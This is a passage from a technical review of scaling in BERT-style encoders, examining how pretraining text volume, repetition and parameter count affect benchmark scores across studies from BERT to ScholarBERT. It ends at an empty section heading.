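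Scores from frozen probes levelled off even earlier. Zhang and colleagues probed the encoders on ten tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or identifying who did what to whom. Their fitted curve reached 90% of the attainable improvement with fewer than 20 million words. They scaled each task so that the best model tested, usually RoBERTa-Base, scored 1, so the curve has to flatten near the largest model even if a larger corpus would have raised scores further. The curve is more useful for showing how early scores rose. On nine of the tasks, most of the rise came before 100 million words. On the tenth, which requires commonsense to work out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

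Fine-tuned scores on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, mostly rose fastest beyond 1 billion words of pretraining text. By 30 billion words, scores had possibly levelled off on only one task, and Zhang and colleagues thought that 10 to 100 times more text would probably bring further gains.

They offer two explanations for the delay. SuperGLUE may depend on knowledge of the world, which models learn slowly from ordinary text. Or an encoder may represent a grammatical feature long before it uses that feature. Earlier work by Warstadt and colleagues supports the second explanation. RoBERTa-type models learned to extract many features from little text, but needed orders of magnitude more text before they tended to rely on those features when generalising.

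Some of the SuperGLUE gain between 1 billion and 30 billion words may come from longer training, because the encoders being compared were not trained in the same way. Those trained on up to 1 billion words used text from Wikipedia and self-published books, and their training stopped when validation loss stopped improving. RoBERTa-Base, trained on 30 billion words, also used news and web pages, and it trained for 500,000 steps with very large batches, or about 2 trillion training tokens. Zhang and colleagues note that their results are in tension with those for T5, where half a billion words sufficed at a fixed number of steps. They suggest that the number of unique tokens may matter less than the number of steps.

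At the smallest scales, more text helps. Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for BERT in Low-Resource Settings*, trained encoders of 16, 51 and 124 million parameters on corpora of 5, 25 and 125 million words in Basque, Spanish, Swahili and Finnish. They conclude that the power laws inferred at large scale do not hold for such small corpora, where an encoder needs more data than those laws imply. The finding held in all four languages, for both the pretraining task and downstream tasks. They also asked when so little text justifies using a transformer rather than a lighter method.

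### Tenfold steps in fresh text

When a corpus is large enough that no text repeats during training, the number of unique tokens equals the number of training tokens, so an experiment measures the effect of raising both. Dervishi and colleagues ran such an experiment with a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. They copied the design of NeoBERT, an encoder with 198 million parameters outside its vocabulary table, and trained it on 1.3, 13 and 130 billion tokens. They compared the results with the published scores of NeoBERT, which was trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

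| Training tokens | GLUE mean (95% interval) | GLUE gain per tenfold increase | MNLI | MTEB average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 76.0 (72.9–79.2) | – | 77.9 | 46.4 |
| 13 billion | 84.6 (81.6–87.4) | 8.6 | 85.2 | 50.0 |
| 130 billion | 88.1 (85.6–90.6) | 3.5 | 89.0 | 51.9 |
| About 2 trillion (NeoBERT) | 88.8 | 0.6 | 88.9 | 51.3 |

The last step is a fifteenfold increase in text, so its gain of 0.7 points works out to 0.6 points per tenfold increase. The share of remaining error removed also fell steeply, from 36% for the first tenfold increase to 23% for the second and 6% for the last step.

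A different team trained NeoBERT, however, and chose its own text and settings. A power law with a floor has three free constants, so it fits the three GLUE means from Dervishi and colleagues exactly. It predicts a score of 89.7 at 2 trillion tokens. NeoBERT's 88.8 is lower, but the margins of error are two or three points wide, and nobody can say how much of the shortfall is due to the change of team. The three matched runs establish diminishing returns, but we can't tell from this table whether scores plateau after 130 billion tokens.

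The tasks contribute very unevenly to the gains. CoLA, the grammaticality task, rose from 28.5 to 56.6 in the first step, which accounts for 3.5 points of the 8.6-point gain. It then reached 64.6, and NeoBERT scores 64.8. The two longest-trained models are level on MNLI, which has a much tighter margin of error, about half a point either way at 130 billion tokens. NeoBERT scores 2.3 points higher on RTE, but that is within the margin of error.

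The 130-billion-token model beat NeoBERT on MTEB, but the comparison is too weak to support Dervishi and colleagues' inference that shorter pretraining led to stronger performance. They trained their own encoders to produce sentence embeddings with a simple procedure based on two inference datasets, but took NeoBERT's scores from a paper that used a different procedure. The ranking also varies by task, with their model ahead on sentence similarity (81.1 to 74.8) and NeoBERT ahead on retrieval (31.6 to 25.4). Across their own three runs, retrieval scores rose from 18.3 to 21.6 to 25.4.

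### The 8.8-trillion-token runs

Park and colleagues used far more text. In October 2026 they reported training two encoders, of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.8 trillion tokens with a masking ratio of 30%. The smaller encoder processed about 59,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 400 for BERT-Large, even using the higher count of BERT-Large's training tokens.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Training programs usually keep it high for most of a run and lower it at the end, and a model tends to improve noticeably as it falls. A copy saved halfway through a run would therefore score worse than a model that had finished training on the same number of tokens, and a curve plotted from such copies would seem to rise late only because of the learning rate. To track scores during training without this distortion, Park and colleagues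 started a side branch at each test point. They lowered the learning rate to zero on the branch, tested the resulting model, and let the main run continue unchanged. For each test they fine-tuned with a range of learning rates and kept the best setting.

Both encoders levelled off on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 at around 1 to 2 trillion tokens. On BEIR, the search benchmark, neither improved significantly after 275 billion tokens, the earliest point tested, so search performance may have levelled off even earlier. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling on both the training and validation text. Park and colleagues also report that a decoder continued to improve where their encoder did not.

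This is good evidence of a plateau. Going from 2 trillion to 8.8 trillion tokens is slightly more than two doublings and took over three quarters of each run's compute. That range includes several tests of finished models, and the pattern appeared at two model sizes, one almost nine times the other. Measurement error also looks manageable. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders from another team, they reproduced the published GLUE averages to within 0.2 points, so they would probably have noticed a gain of half a point, though they could have missed smaller ones. That check does not cover variation between pretraining runs, and each size had only one run.

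Park and colleagues put the levelling-off point at 2 to 3 trillion tokens, a figure specific to their setup, which used masking ratios of 3% and 6%. This is consistent with RoBERTa, which was still gaining on SQuAD 2.0 at 2.1 trillion training tokens. Most of the benefit seems to come much earlier, though. A 150-million-parameter encoder that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens at 30% masking scored 88.3 on GLUE, barely above the 88.1 that Dervishi and colleagues got from a somewhat larger model trained on 130 billion tokens.

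### Whether repetition explains the plateau

Few corpora contain 8.8 trillion tokens of good text, so the long runs probably repeated text. Park and colleagues list a mixture of 1.23 trillion unique tokens, and their final models trained on 2 trillion, an average of 1.63 passes. They state that all their experiments used the same mixture but give the number of passes only for the 2-trillion-token budget. If the long runs kept the same proportions, they averaged about seven passes: five over the largest web corpus, ten over the code and academic papers, and twelve over the mathematics. If so, the scores might have levelled off because the encoders ran out of new text.

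Repetition cannot have caused the plateau, because the plateau began before the encoders had repeated much text. At 1 to 2 trillion tokens they had made only 0.8 to 1.6 passes over the corpus, and when search performance levelled off they had seen less than a quarter of it. Repetition could still have helped to keep scores flat afterwards, by making the later tokens less useful than new ones would have been.

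Research on decoders gives an idea of how much less valuable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that training on repeated text is beneficial, with diminishing returns, and extends the usual scaling law to allow for the decay. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains the formula. With U unique tokens and E passes, the number of training tokens is U × E, but the loss behaves as if the model had trained on a smaller number of fresh ones:

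D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

The constant R determines how slowly repeated text loses value. After one pass, D′ equals U. As the number of passes grows, D′ approaches (1 + R) × U, so repeating a corpus any number of times is worth no more than one pass over a corpus 1 + R times as large.

Nobody has measured R for these encoders, but the conclusion depends little on its value. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 1.23 trillion tokens, using two illustrative values of R.

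| Training tokens | Passes | Equivalent fresh tokens if R = 15 | Equivalent fresh tokens if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 1.6 | 2.0 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| 8.8 trillion | 7.2 | 7.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

Even in the pessimistic case, the second part of the run was equivalent to more than one doubling of fresh text. If each doubling still raised GLUE or SQuAD 2.0 scores appreciably, at least one such gain should have appeared.

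Encoders may tolerate repeated text better than decoders do. On each pass over a sentence, a decoder has to predict the same words from the same context, while an encoder has to fill in a new selection of hidden words. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* found that diffusion models, which commonly learn by filling in hidden tokens as encoders do, outperform ordinary decoders when data is limited. The French encoder that made 400 passes over 4 GB did about as well on most tasks as the one that made 12 passes over the full corpus. Larger corpora may also tolerate more repetition. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of linear regression which found that larger datasets can be repeated more. If that carries over to language, seven passes over a trillion tokens should do less harm than seven over a billion.

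Repetition may matter more for the other half of the finding, that the loss kept falling. Training loss on text the encoder has already seen several times can fall partly because of memorisation. Validation text is meant to exclude this effect, but Park and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and their training mixture includes Wikipedia. On the same assumption about proportions, the long runs went through Wikipedia about ten times. Unless Park and colleagues removed the validation articles from the training text, some of the late improvement in validation loss could also come from memorisation. Task scores would still have plateaued, but the contrast with the steadily falling loss would be weaker. Measuring loss on a validation set that shares no documents with the mixture would settle the question with little compute. A second long run on a fresh corpus would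 also settle it, but would take much more.

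## What more parameters add

Encoders with more parameters usually score higher after fine-tuning, from BERT's own experiments in 2018 up to a multilingual encoder with 10.7 billion parameters. Doubling the parameter count beyond BERT-Base's size typically adds a point or two at most, and the gain tends to shrink as models grow. The best-known exception, a BERT that got much worse when researchers widened it, was a training failure. Frozen features can worsen in larger encoders even when fine-tuned scores rise.

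### BERT's own experiment

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT models with different numbers of layers, vector widths and attention heads, and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. They fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the results. The parameter counts in the table are approximations from the formula 12 × layers × width², which leaves out the vocabulary table. Aßenmacher and colleagues use the same formula.

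| Layers | Width | Heads | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 21 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 42 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 42 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 (BERT-Base) | 768 | 12 | 85 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 151 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 (BERT-Large) | 1,024 | 16 | 302 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Every increase in size raised all three scores, but with clearly diminishing returns. With 12 heads, going from 3 to 6 layers added 4.0 points on MNLI, and going from 6 to 12 added 2.5. The step from BERT-Base to BERT-Large added 2.2 points over 1.8 doublings in size, or 1.2 points per doubling. The share of remaining errors removed per doubling also fell, from 18% to 14% to 8%. The two six-layer models have the same number of parameters, but the one with more heads scored 1.3 points higher on MNLI, so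 size was not the only influence.

Devlin and colleagues believed their work was the first to show convincingly that extreme model sizes bring large improvements even on very small tasks, if pretraining is sufficient. One such task is MRPC, a paraphrase task with only 3,600 labelled training examples. Accuracy rose by 8 points over the whole table, but 6.9 of those points came from scaling up to BERT-Base. The remaining 1.1 points amount to four or five sentence pairs, since the development set has only about 400.

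The GLUE test results for BERT-Base and BERT-Large add three more tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. BERT-Large led by 8.4 points on CoLA and 3.7 on RTE, but only by 0.7 on sentence similarity (STS-B) and 0.4 on MRPC. It also benefited from several fine-tuning restarts on small datasets. The experiment is good evidence that a larger encoder does not perform worse than a smaller one when labelled data is limited, though how much it helps depends heavily on the task.

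### A larger BERT that did worse

In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) built BERT-xlarge by doubling BERT-Large's width to 2,048 and keeping its 24 layers, which raised the parameter count from 334 million to 1.27 billion. They pretrained both models on books and Wikipedia for 125,000 steps with the same settings. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, BERT-Large answered 73.9% correctly and BERT-xlarge only 54.3%. BERT-xlarge also did worse than BERT-Base on every task they tried.

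BERT-xlarge probably did worse because training failed to find a good set of weights, rather than because of a size limit somewhere between 334 million and 1.27 billion parameters. It was also worse than BERT-Large at the pretraining task, predicting masked words in held-out text, and showed no obvious sign of overfitting. Extra width, like extra depth, should not make a network less capable. Lan and colleagues concluded that a model like BERT-xlarge is harder to train.

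The same paper's alternative design, ALBERT, is also evidence against a limit on width. All its layers share one set of weights, which greatly reduces the number of parameters and seems to make training more stable. ALBERT scored 68.5% on RACE at a width of 1,024, 74.8% at 2,048 and 82.3% at 4,096, so it was still improving at the width where BERT had collapsed.

### Moving the layer normalisation

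In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) found a remedy that changes the order of operations inside each layer and keeps separate weights for every layer.

A transformer layer applies attention, then a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each of these two parts is accompanied by a residual connection and layer normalisation. The residual connection adds the part's input to its output, so the part only has to compute a change to the vector. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and offset.

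In the original BERT, a vector x goes through a layer like this:

1. Attention computes a change from x.
2. The residual connection adds the change to x.
3. Layer normalisation rescales the sum.
4. The feed-forward network computes a change from the rescaled vector, the residual connection adds it, and layer normalisation rescales the sum again.

In the rearranged layer, normalisation comes first:

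1. Layer normalisation rescales a copy of x.
2. Attention computes a change from the copy.
3. The residual connection adds the change to the original x, which nothing has rescaled.
4. The feed-forward network goes through the same three steps.

The original order computes LN(x + F(x)) and the new order computes x + F(LN(x)), where F is either the attention or the feed-forward sublayer and LN is layer normalisation.

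The usual explanation for the benefit is that the new order lets x reach the top of the network through additions alone, and lets the corrections computed during training pass from the output back to the early layers just as directly. In the original order, a 24-layer encoder rescales the running sum 48 times. If every change were as large as the vector it joined, each rescaling would divide the original contribution by about 1.4, and all 48 together would make it about 17 million times smaller. The real effect is milder because the changes are smaller than that at the start of training, but the corrections go through the same rescaling on their way back.

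Shoeybi and colleagues tested the change by training encoders of 336 million and 752 million parameters and comparing the two orders. The original order worked well at the smaller size but was unstable at the larger one, where the new order trained stably and reached a lower training loss. They then used the new order to train models of three sizes on the same 174 GB of text. One of these, with 1.3 billion parameters, has the same depth and width as the BERT-xlarge that had failed.

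| Test | 336 million | 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion | Gain per doubling, first step | Gain per doubling, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| QQP | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 88.1 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| RACE | 83.0 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Doubling the width lowered Lan and colleagues' RACE score by almost 20 points, but it raised Shoeybi and colleagues' score by 4.3, and then tripling the parameters added another 2.2. Returns diminish on all four tests, but the last gain is small enough to look like a plateau only on QQP. The gain from the second increase may also understate the benefit of size, because Shoeybi and colleagues tested the largest model after 1.5 million training steps and the other two after 2 million.

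The order of operations may not fully explain why the 1.3-billion-parameter model succeeded. Shoeybi and colleagues also used more text, a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate than Lan and colleagues (0.0001 instead of 0.00176), and they compared the two orders directly only up to 752 million parameters. Whatever the cause, the supposed size limit disappeared once the training worked. A larger encoder's worse score is therefore weak evidence of a limit until someone has ruled out a training problem, and this also applies to ScholarBERT-XL, a later encoder in this size range.

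### Stored weights and computation

A parameter count usually reflects both how many separate numbers a network stores and how much arithmetic it does for each token. ALBERT separates the two by reusing the same weights across layers. Its widest version stores 235 million parameters, about 70% of BERT-Large's total, but trains at about a third of BERT-Large's speed. When Lan and colleagues trained both models for similar times, 32 to 34 hours, ALBERT averaged 88.7 over five tasks and BERT-Large 87.2. An encoder can evidently improve with fewer parameters if it does more computation per token.

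They also ran the opposite comparison, keeping computation about the same while changing the number of stored weights. A 12-layer model with shared weights had 31 million parameters and averaged 79.8. With separate weights for each layer, it had 108 million and averaged 82.3, a gain of about 1.4 points per doubling of parameters. Most of the gain came from giving each layer its own feed-forward weights, which raised the average to 81.6 even with attention weights still shared. Separate attention weights with a shared feed-forward network reached only 79.5.

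Stored weights and computation both help. In most encoders, every layer has separate weights, so adding parameters also adds computation, and their scores cannot be used to separate the two effects.

### Encoders of up to 10.7 billion parameters

Developers scaled encoders far less than decoders. *METRO* (Bajaj, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) lists DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters, a Megatron model with 3.9 billion and ERNIE 3.0 with 10 billion among the largest earlier encoders. The largest ordinary decoder it lists had 530 billion. The evidence on how size affects encoders therefore covers a much narrower range.

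The largest encoder with results for several sizes is XLM-R, a masked language model for 100 languages. Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021) extended it from 550 million parameters to 3.5 billion (XL) and 10.7 billion (XXL) in *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*. XNLI tests inference in 15 languages, and XQuAD tests question answering in 11.

| | Large, 550 million | XL, 3.5 billion | XXL, 10.7 billion |
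|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| XNLI, fine-tuned on English only | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| XNLI, fine-tuned on all 15 languages | 83.6 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| XQuAD (F1) | 76.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Mean of five English GLUE tasks | 91.9 | 93.0 | 93.2 |

The step from Large to XL is hard to interpret because Goyal and colleagues trained XL and XXL on a twelfth as many tokens as Large to keep the total compute similar. XL's lead over Large therefore probably understates what the extra parameters could add. The step from XL to XXL is easier to interpret because the two models had the same corpus, batch size and number of steps. That increase of 1.6 doublings in parameters added 0.8 and 0.6 points on the two versions of XNLI, 1.1 on XQuAD and 0.2 on GLUE.

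mT5, a multilingual version of T5 trained to generate text, gained more from a similar increase in size. Going from 3.7 to 13 billion parameters raised its XNLI scores by 1.6 points with English fine-tuning and 3.0 with fine-tuning on all languages. Goyal and colleagues suggest that generative models may scale better than masked language models. They also point out that mT5 had a corpus 38 times as large and twice as many training tokens, and either could explain the difference.

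The Swahili results support the explanation that the models had too little text. When Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English only, a nineteenfold increase in parameters raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 76.2%. The second-smallest mT5 in their comparison, which has fewer parameters than XLM-R XXL, scored 81.0%. Goyal and colleagues suspect that their larger models had learned all they could from the corpus. If so, the small gains from XL to XXL reflect a shortage of text at least as much as a limit on what added parameters can do.

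The English scores in this series are also weak evidence of how well a large English-only encoder would do, because XLM-R spreads its capacity over 100 languages. On the five GLUE tasks, the 10.7-billion-parameter model beat RoBERTa, an English encoder with about a thirtieth of its parameters, by only 0.3 points.

Bajaj and colleagues trained METRO-LM, whose largest version has 64 layers and 5.4 billion parameters. They argue that randomly masked words become uninformative late in pretraining, once the encoder has learned the easy patterns. METRO-LM therefore uses a form of replaced-token detection, in which the encoder learns to spot words substituted by a small model. The substitutes become harder to spot as the small model improves. METRO-LM set new records on GLUE and SuperGLUE, matched human accuracy on MNLI, and outperformed models with nearly twice as many parameters.

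METRO-LM was trained stably with BERT's original order of layer normalisation at more than four times the size at which Lan and colleagues saw training with that order fail. Bajaj and colleagues kept the original order because they regard the rearranged one as easier to train but less effective. They stabilised training by other means, including a different scaling of the starting weights.

The records are less useful for measuring what parameters add, because METRO-LM combined its size with a new pretraining objective, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a different way of encoding word positions and a new fine-tuning recipe.

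### Three sizes with one recipe

Park and colleagues recently compared models with far fewer differences between them. They trained 24-layer encoders of 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. Each model trained on 2 trillion tokens with 15% masking and 1 trillion with 50% masking.

| Test and masking ratio | 150 million | 380 million | 1.3 billion | Gain per doubling, first step | Gain per doubling, second step |
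|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 15% | 88.9 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| BEIR, 15% | 43.8 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GLUE, 50% | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| BEIR, 50% | 45.0 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The step from 150 to 380 million parameters is log₂(380/150) = 1.34 doublings, and the step from 380 million to 1.3 billion is 1.77. With 15% masking, the GLUE score therefore rose by 1.3/1.34 = 0.97 points per doubling in the first step and 1.6/1.77 = 0.90 in the second. The gap to a perfect score shrank from 11.1 to 9.8 to 8.2 points, so each doubling removed 9% to 10% of the remaining error. By that measure, returns on GLUE did not diminish. On BEIR, the gain per doubling halved.

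Excluding the vocabulary table from the parameter count changes the results little, though it holds a quarter of the smallest model's parameters. The gains per doubling become 0.85 and 0.84 on GLUE and 1.4 and 0.7 on BEIR.

Three models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, though, and the result depends heavily on the middle one. If its GLUE score were 0.3 points lower, the gains per doubling would be 0.7 and 1.1; if it were 0.3 points higher, they would be 1.2 and 0.7. Zhong and colleagues found variation of about that size between repeated runs of BERT on MNLI. An error of 0.3 points would not eliminate the decline on BEIR.

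The results with 50% masking are another reason for caution about the claim that the gain per doubling stays constant, since the gain on GLUE fell from 1.6 points to 0.6. The average gain over the whole range is much more secure, at 0.9 points per doubling with 15% masking and 1.0 with 50%.

The two steps also changed the network in different ways. From 150 to 380 million parameters, the width grew by only a third, while the feed-forward network's inner layer tripled. From 380 million to 1.3 billion, the width doubled and the inner layer slightly less than doubled. These two kinds of growth may help classification and search to different degrees.

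Even with these reservations, the results show that the larger encoders in this study level off at higher scores as training tokens increase. In Park and colleagues' long runs, neither the smallest nor the largest size gained measurably on GLUE between 2 and 8.8 trillion tokens, although training compute increased 4.4-fold. Multiplying the parameters by 4.4 instead would take about as much compute and, at the average rate in the table, would add about 2 points on GLUE and 2.5 on BEIR. The long runs used 30% masking, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is too large for the masking ratio to explain.

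Training on more tokens is a one-time expense, but adding parameters makes the encoder slower every time it runs. A company processing billions of documents may sensibly choose a 150-million-parameter encoder even though a larger one would score higher.

### Comparing published models

Aßenmacher and colleagues warn that published encoders differ in their corpora, training steps and batch sizes, and often in design and pretraining objective, so nobody can tell which difference caused a gain. Plotting the encoders' scores against size therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding parameters.

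Comparing GLUE scores across different encoders can give a misleading estimate of what more parameters add. In the scores that Park and colleagues compiled, BERT-Base has 110 million parameters and scores 84.7, while the larger of two Ettin encoders has 395 million and scores 90.8, which suggests a gain of 3.3 points per doubling of parameters. But Park and colleagues' own final model has 152 million parameters and scores 89.5, while RoBERTa-Large has 355 million and scores 88.9, which suggests a loss of half a point per doubling. The newer models had better recipes and far more training text, advantages unrelated to their size.

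A better training recipe can also raise the score of a network of a given size. Park and colleagues made a second 380-million-parameter encoder by cutting down the 1.3-billion-parameter one and training the result to imitate the original's predictions. With 15% masking, it scored 90.8 on GLUE, compared with 90.2 for the encoder they had trained from scratch. That 0.6-point gain is about two thirds of the gain from doubling the parameters.

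Comparing sizes within one family removes much of the problem, because the same team usually trained both models in a similar way:

| Family | Parameters (millions) | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 and 334 | 84.7 to 85.2 | 36.7 to 38.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 and 355 | 86.4 to 88.9 | 39.6 to 42.8 |
| GTE-en-MLM | 137 and 434 | 85.6 to 87.6 | 42.4 to 39.4 |
| ModernBERT | 149 and 395 | 88.4 to 90.4 | 42.6 to 45.2 |
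| Ettin | 149 and 395 | 88.9 to 90.8 | 42.4 to 45.9 |

The larger model scores higher on GLUE in all five families, by about 2 points in most, and on BEIR in four. In the fifth, GTE-en-MLM, the larger model scores 3 points lower on BEIR. Since the other families gained, the cause is more likely a problem with that model's pretraining or fine-tuning than its size. BERT's gain of 0.5 on GLUE looks oddly small, because Devlin and colleagues reported a gain of 2.5 on the test data. The two comparisons use different test items, metrics and fine-tuning, and such choices can evidently change the measured benefit of size severalfold.

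Weller, Ricci and colleagues designed Ettin for controlled comparison, which makes it especially useful here. They trained encoders and matching decoders at a series of sizes up to 1 billion parameters (*Seq vs Seq*, 2026). Between the 149- and 395-million-parameter encoders, scores rose by 1.4 points on GLUE and 2.5 on BEIR per doubling of parameters, somewhat more than Park and colleagues' encoders gained over almost the same range.

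The same two Ettin encoders differ more on some other tests than on GLUE, where the larger one led by only 1.9 points. Park and colleagues fine-tuned both on MultiCoNER v2, in which a model has to identify 33 types of name in short, lower-case sentences, and the larger encoder led by 4.9 points (62.3 to 57.4). On RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two chatbot answers, it led by 6.4 points (76.7 to 70.3).

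## The ScholarBERT study and its claim of an upper bound

In May 2022, Hong and colleagues argued that their experiments with ScholarBERT, a family of encoders for scientific text, "establish an upper bound" on how well BERT-based architectures can do on scientific tasks. The published version, *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (Hong, Ajith and colleagues, 2023), omits that claim. The study's tables include higher scores from a much smaller encoder of the same type, so it is a useful test case for whether a plateau in performance can be read as an upper bound.

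The results support the narrower conclusion that, given the same number of training steps, an encoder trained on 2.2 billion tokens of research papers finds names in scientific text about as well as one trained on 221 billion.

### Seven encoders, all trained for the same number of steps

Public.Resource.Org, a California nonprofit, supplied 85 million journal articles as PDF files, and Hong and colleagues used the text of about 75 million of them. Biomedicine accounts for 45% of the articles, technology for 23% and the physical sciences for 20%. The full corpus has 221 billion tokens, and random samples of 10% and 1% of it have 22 billion and 2.2 billion.

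ScholarBERT has BERT-Large's design and 340 million parameters. ScholarBERT-XL has 770 million parameters, with 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. Separate versions of ScholarBERT were trained on the 1% sample, the 10% sample and the full corpus, and separate versions of ScholarBERT-XL on the 1% sample and the full corpus. Two more models of the smaller size were trained with BERT's Wikipedia and book text added, one to the 10% sample and the other to the full corpus.

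Every model trained for about 33,000 steps of 32,768 sequences each, regardless of corpus size. In the first version of the paper, Hong and colleagues count this as 165 passes over the 1% sample, 16 over the 10% sample and one over the full corpus. The 165 passes imply roughly 360 billion training tokens (165 × 2.2 billion), which would be 1.6 passes over the full corpus. In the published version, they write that 10,000 steps covered a third of the corpus, which implies a total closer to 220 billion tokens.

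Whichever figure is right, all models of the same size were trained with the same compute, so comparing the corpora can't show the effect of adding compute. The runs were also short compared with RoBERTa's longest run, which used 2.1 trillion training tokens.

The published version uses 12 tasks. Eight are named-entity recognition, such as finding chemicals and diseases in biomedical abstracts. Two are relation extraction, where the model decides how two things in a text are related, such as whether a chemical activates or blocks a protein. In the last two, the model predicts a paper's field from its title and decides whether an abstract is about batteries. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the F1 scores. They call an improvement significant if it exceeds one point, a rule of thumb rather than a statistical test.

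### A hundred times more text

The table gives the task means for the ScholarBERT models and three of the seven existing encoders in the comparison.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Unique tokens (billions) | Mean of 8 name-finding tasks | Mean of 4 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarBERT | 340 | 2.2 | 76.1 | 80.9 |
| ScholarBERT | 340 | 22 | 76.0 | 81.2 |
| ScholarBERT | 340 | 221 | 76.5 | 82.3 |
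| ScholarBERT with Wikipedia and books | 340 | 25 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| ScholarBERT with Wikipedia and books | 340 | 224 | 75.6 | 82.1 |
| ScholarBERT-XL | 770 | 2.2 | 76.1 | 81.9 |
| ScholarBERT-XL | 770 | 221 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 3.3 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| BERT-Large | 340 | 3.3 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| PubMedBERT | 110 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 84.9 |

At the smaller size, going from 1% of the corpus to all of it changed F1 by less than a point on 8 of the 12 tasks. Hong and colleagues report 10 such tasks for ScholarBERT-XL, but by the scores they list there are only 6. F1 fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on four others, so 10 is the number of tasks on which the larger corpus did not raise F1 by more than a point.

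Extra text made almost no difference to how well the models found names. The mean score rose by 0.4 points for the smaller model and fell by 0.4 for the larger. This fits the results for CamemBERT and T5, where a modest corpus was also enough at a fixed training length. In *SciLaD*, Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) trained a RoBERTa encoder on a new corpus built from more than 10 million papers, and it performed about as well as other scientific encoders of similar size. That result also fits the pattern, but the encoders differ in too many other ways for it to be a test of corpus size.

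Scores on relation extraction changed more. On SciERC, which covers abstracts about AI, training on the full corpus raised the score by 3.2 points at the smaller size and 6.1 at the larger. On ChemProt, which covers chemicals and proteins, it raised the score by 4.6 points at the smaller size but lowered it by 1.4 at the larger. The score on the battery task fell by 2.3 points at one size and rose by 6.7 at the other, but neither change means much because some ScholarBERT models varied widely on this task between fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of up to 5.8 points, against 0.2 for BERT-Large.

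The models with added Wikipedia and book text give some idea of how much scores can change for reasons other than corpus size. The added text enlarged the full corpus by only 1.5%, yet five of the twelve scores changed by more than a point, compared with four when the corpus grew a hundredfold. Chance differences between pretraining runs may explain this, but both models with the added text scored about 0.8 points lower on names than their counterparts without it, which hints at a more consistent cause, perhaps a different vocabulary.

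"A hundredfold" also overstates how much more useful text the full corpus supplied. According to the formula researchers use for repeated text in decoders (with R = 15), 165 passes over 2.2 billion tokens are equivalent to about 35 billion new tokens. On that estimate, the full corpus supplied six to ten times as much useful text. If repeated text helps encoders more than it helps decoders, the difference was smaller still.

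### Twice as many parameters

Larger encoders did better at relation extraction in every comparison of two sizes trained on the same text:

| Training text | Parameters (millions) | SciERC relations | ChemProt relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and books (BERT) | 110 and 340 | 75.0 to 80.1 | 83.7 to 88.1 |
| 1% of the scientific corpus | 340 and 770 | 73.0 to 74.9 | 83.0 to 90.6 |
| All of the scientific corpus | 340 and 770 | 76.2 to 81.0 | 87.6 to 89.2 |

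These six gains range from 1.6 to 7.6 points. Hong and colleagues note the pattern and conclude that the nature of the task matters more than the size of the model. That seems fair for these tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a general upper bound, because scores on two tasks were still rising at the largest size they tried.

On the eight named entity recognition tasks, however, ScholarBERT-XL with the full corpus scored lower than the smaller ScholarBERT every time, by 0.8 points on average. BERT-Large had beaten BERT-Base on seven of the eight, with an average lead of 1.7 points.

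Because these scores fell instead of levelling off, poor training is a plausible cause. All the ScholarBERT models used the same learning rate and other pretraining settings, which were not retuned for the larger design. If ScholarBERT-XL also kept BERT's original order of layer normalisation, it was close to the 752 million parameters at which Shoeybi and colleagues found that order unstable. Training can't have failed as badly as it did for the BERT-xlarge of Lan and colleagues, or relation extraction would have suffered as well, but it may still have kept the larger model from performing as well as it could.

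### A smaller encoder with higher scores

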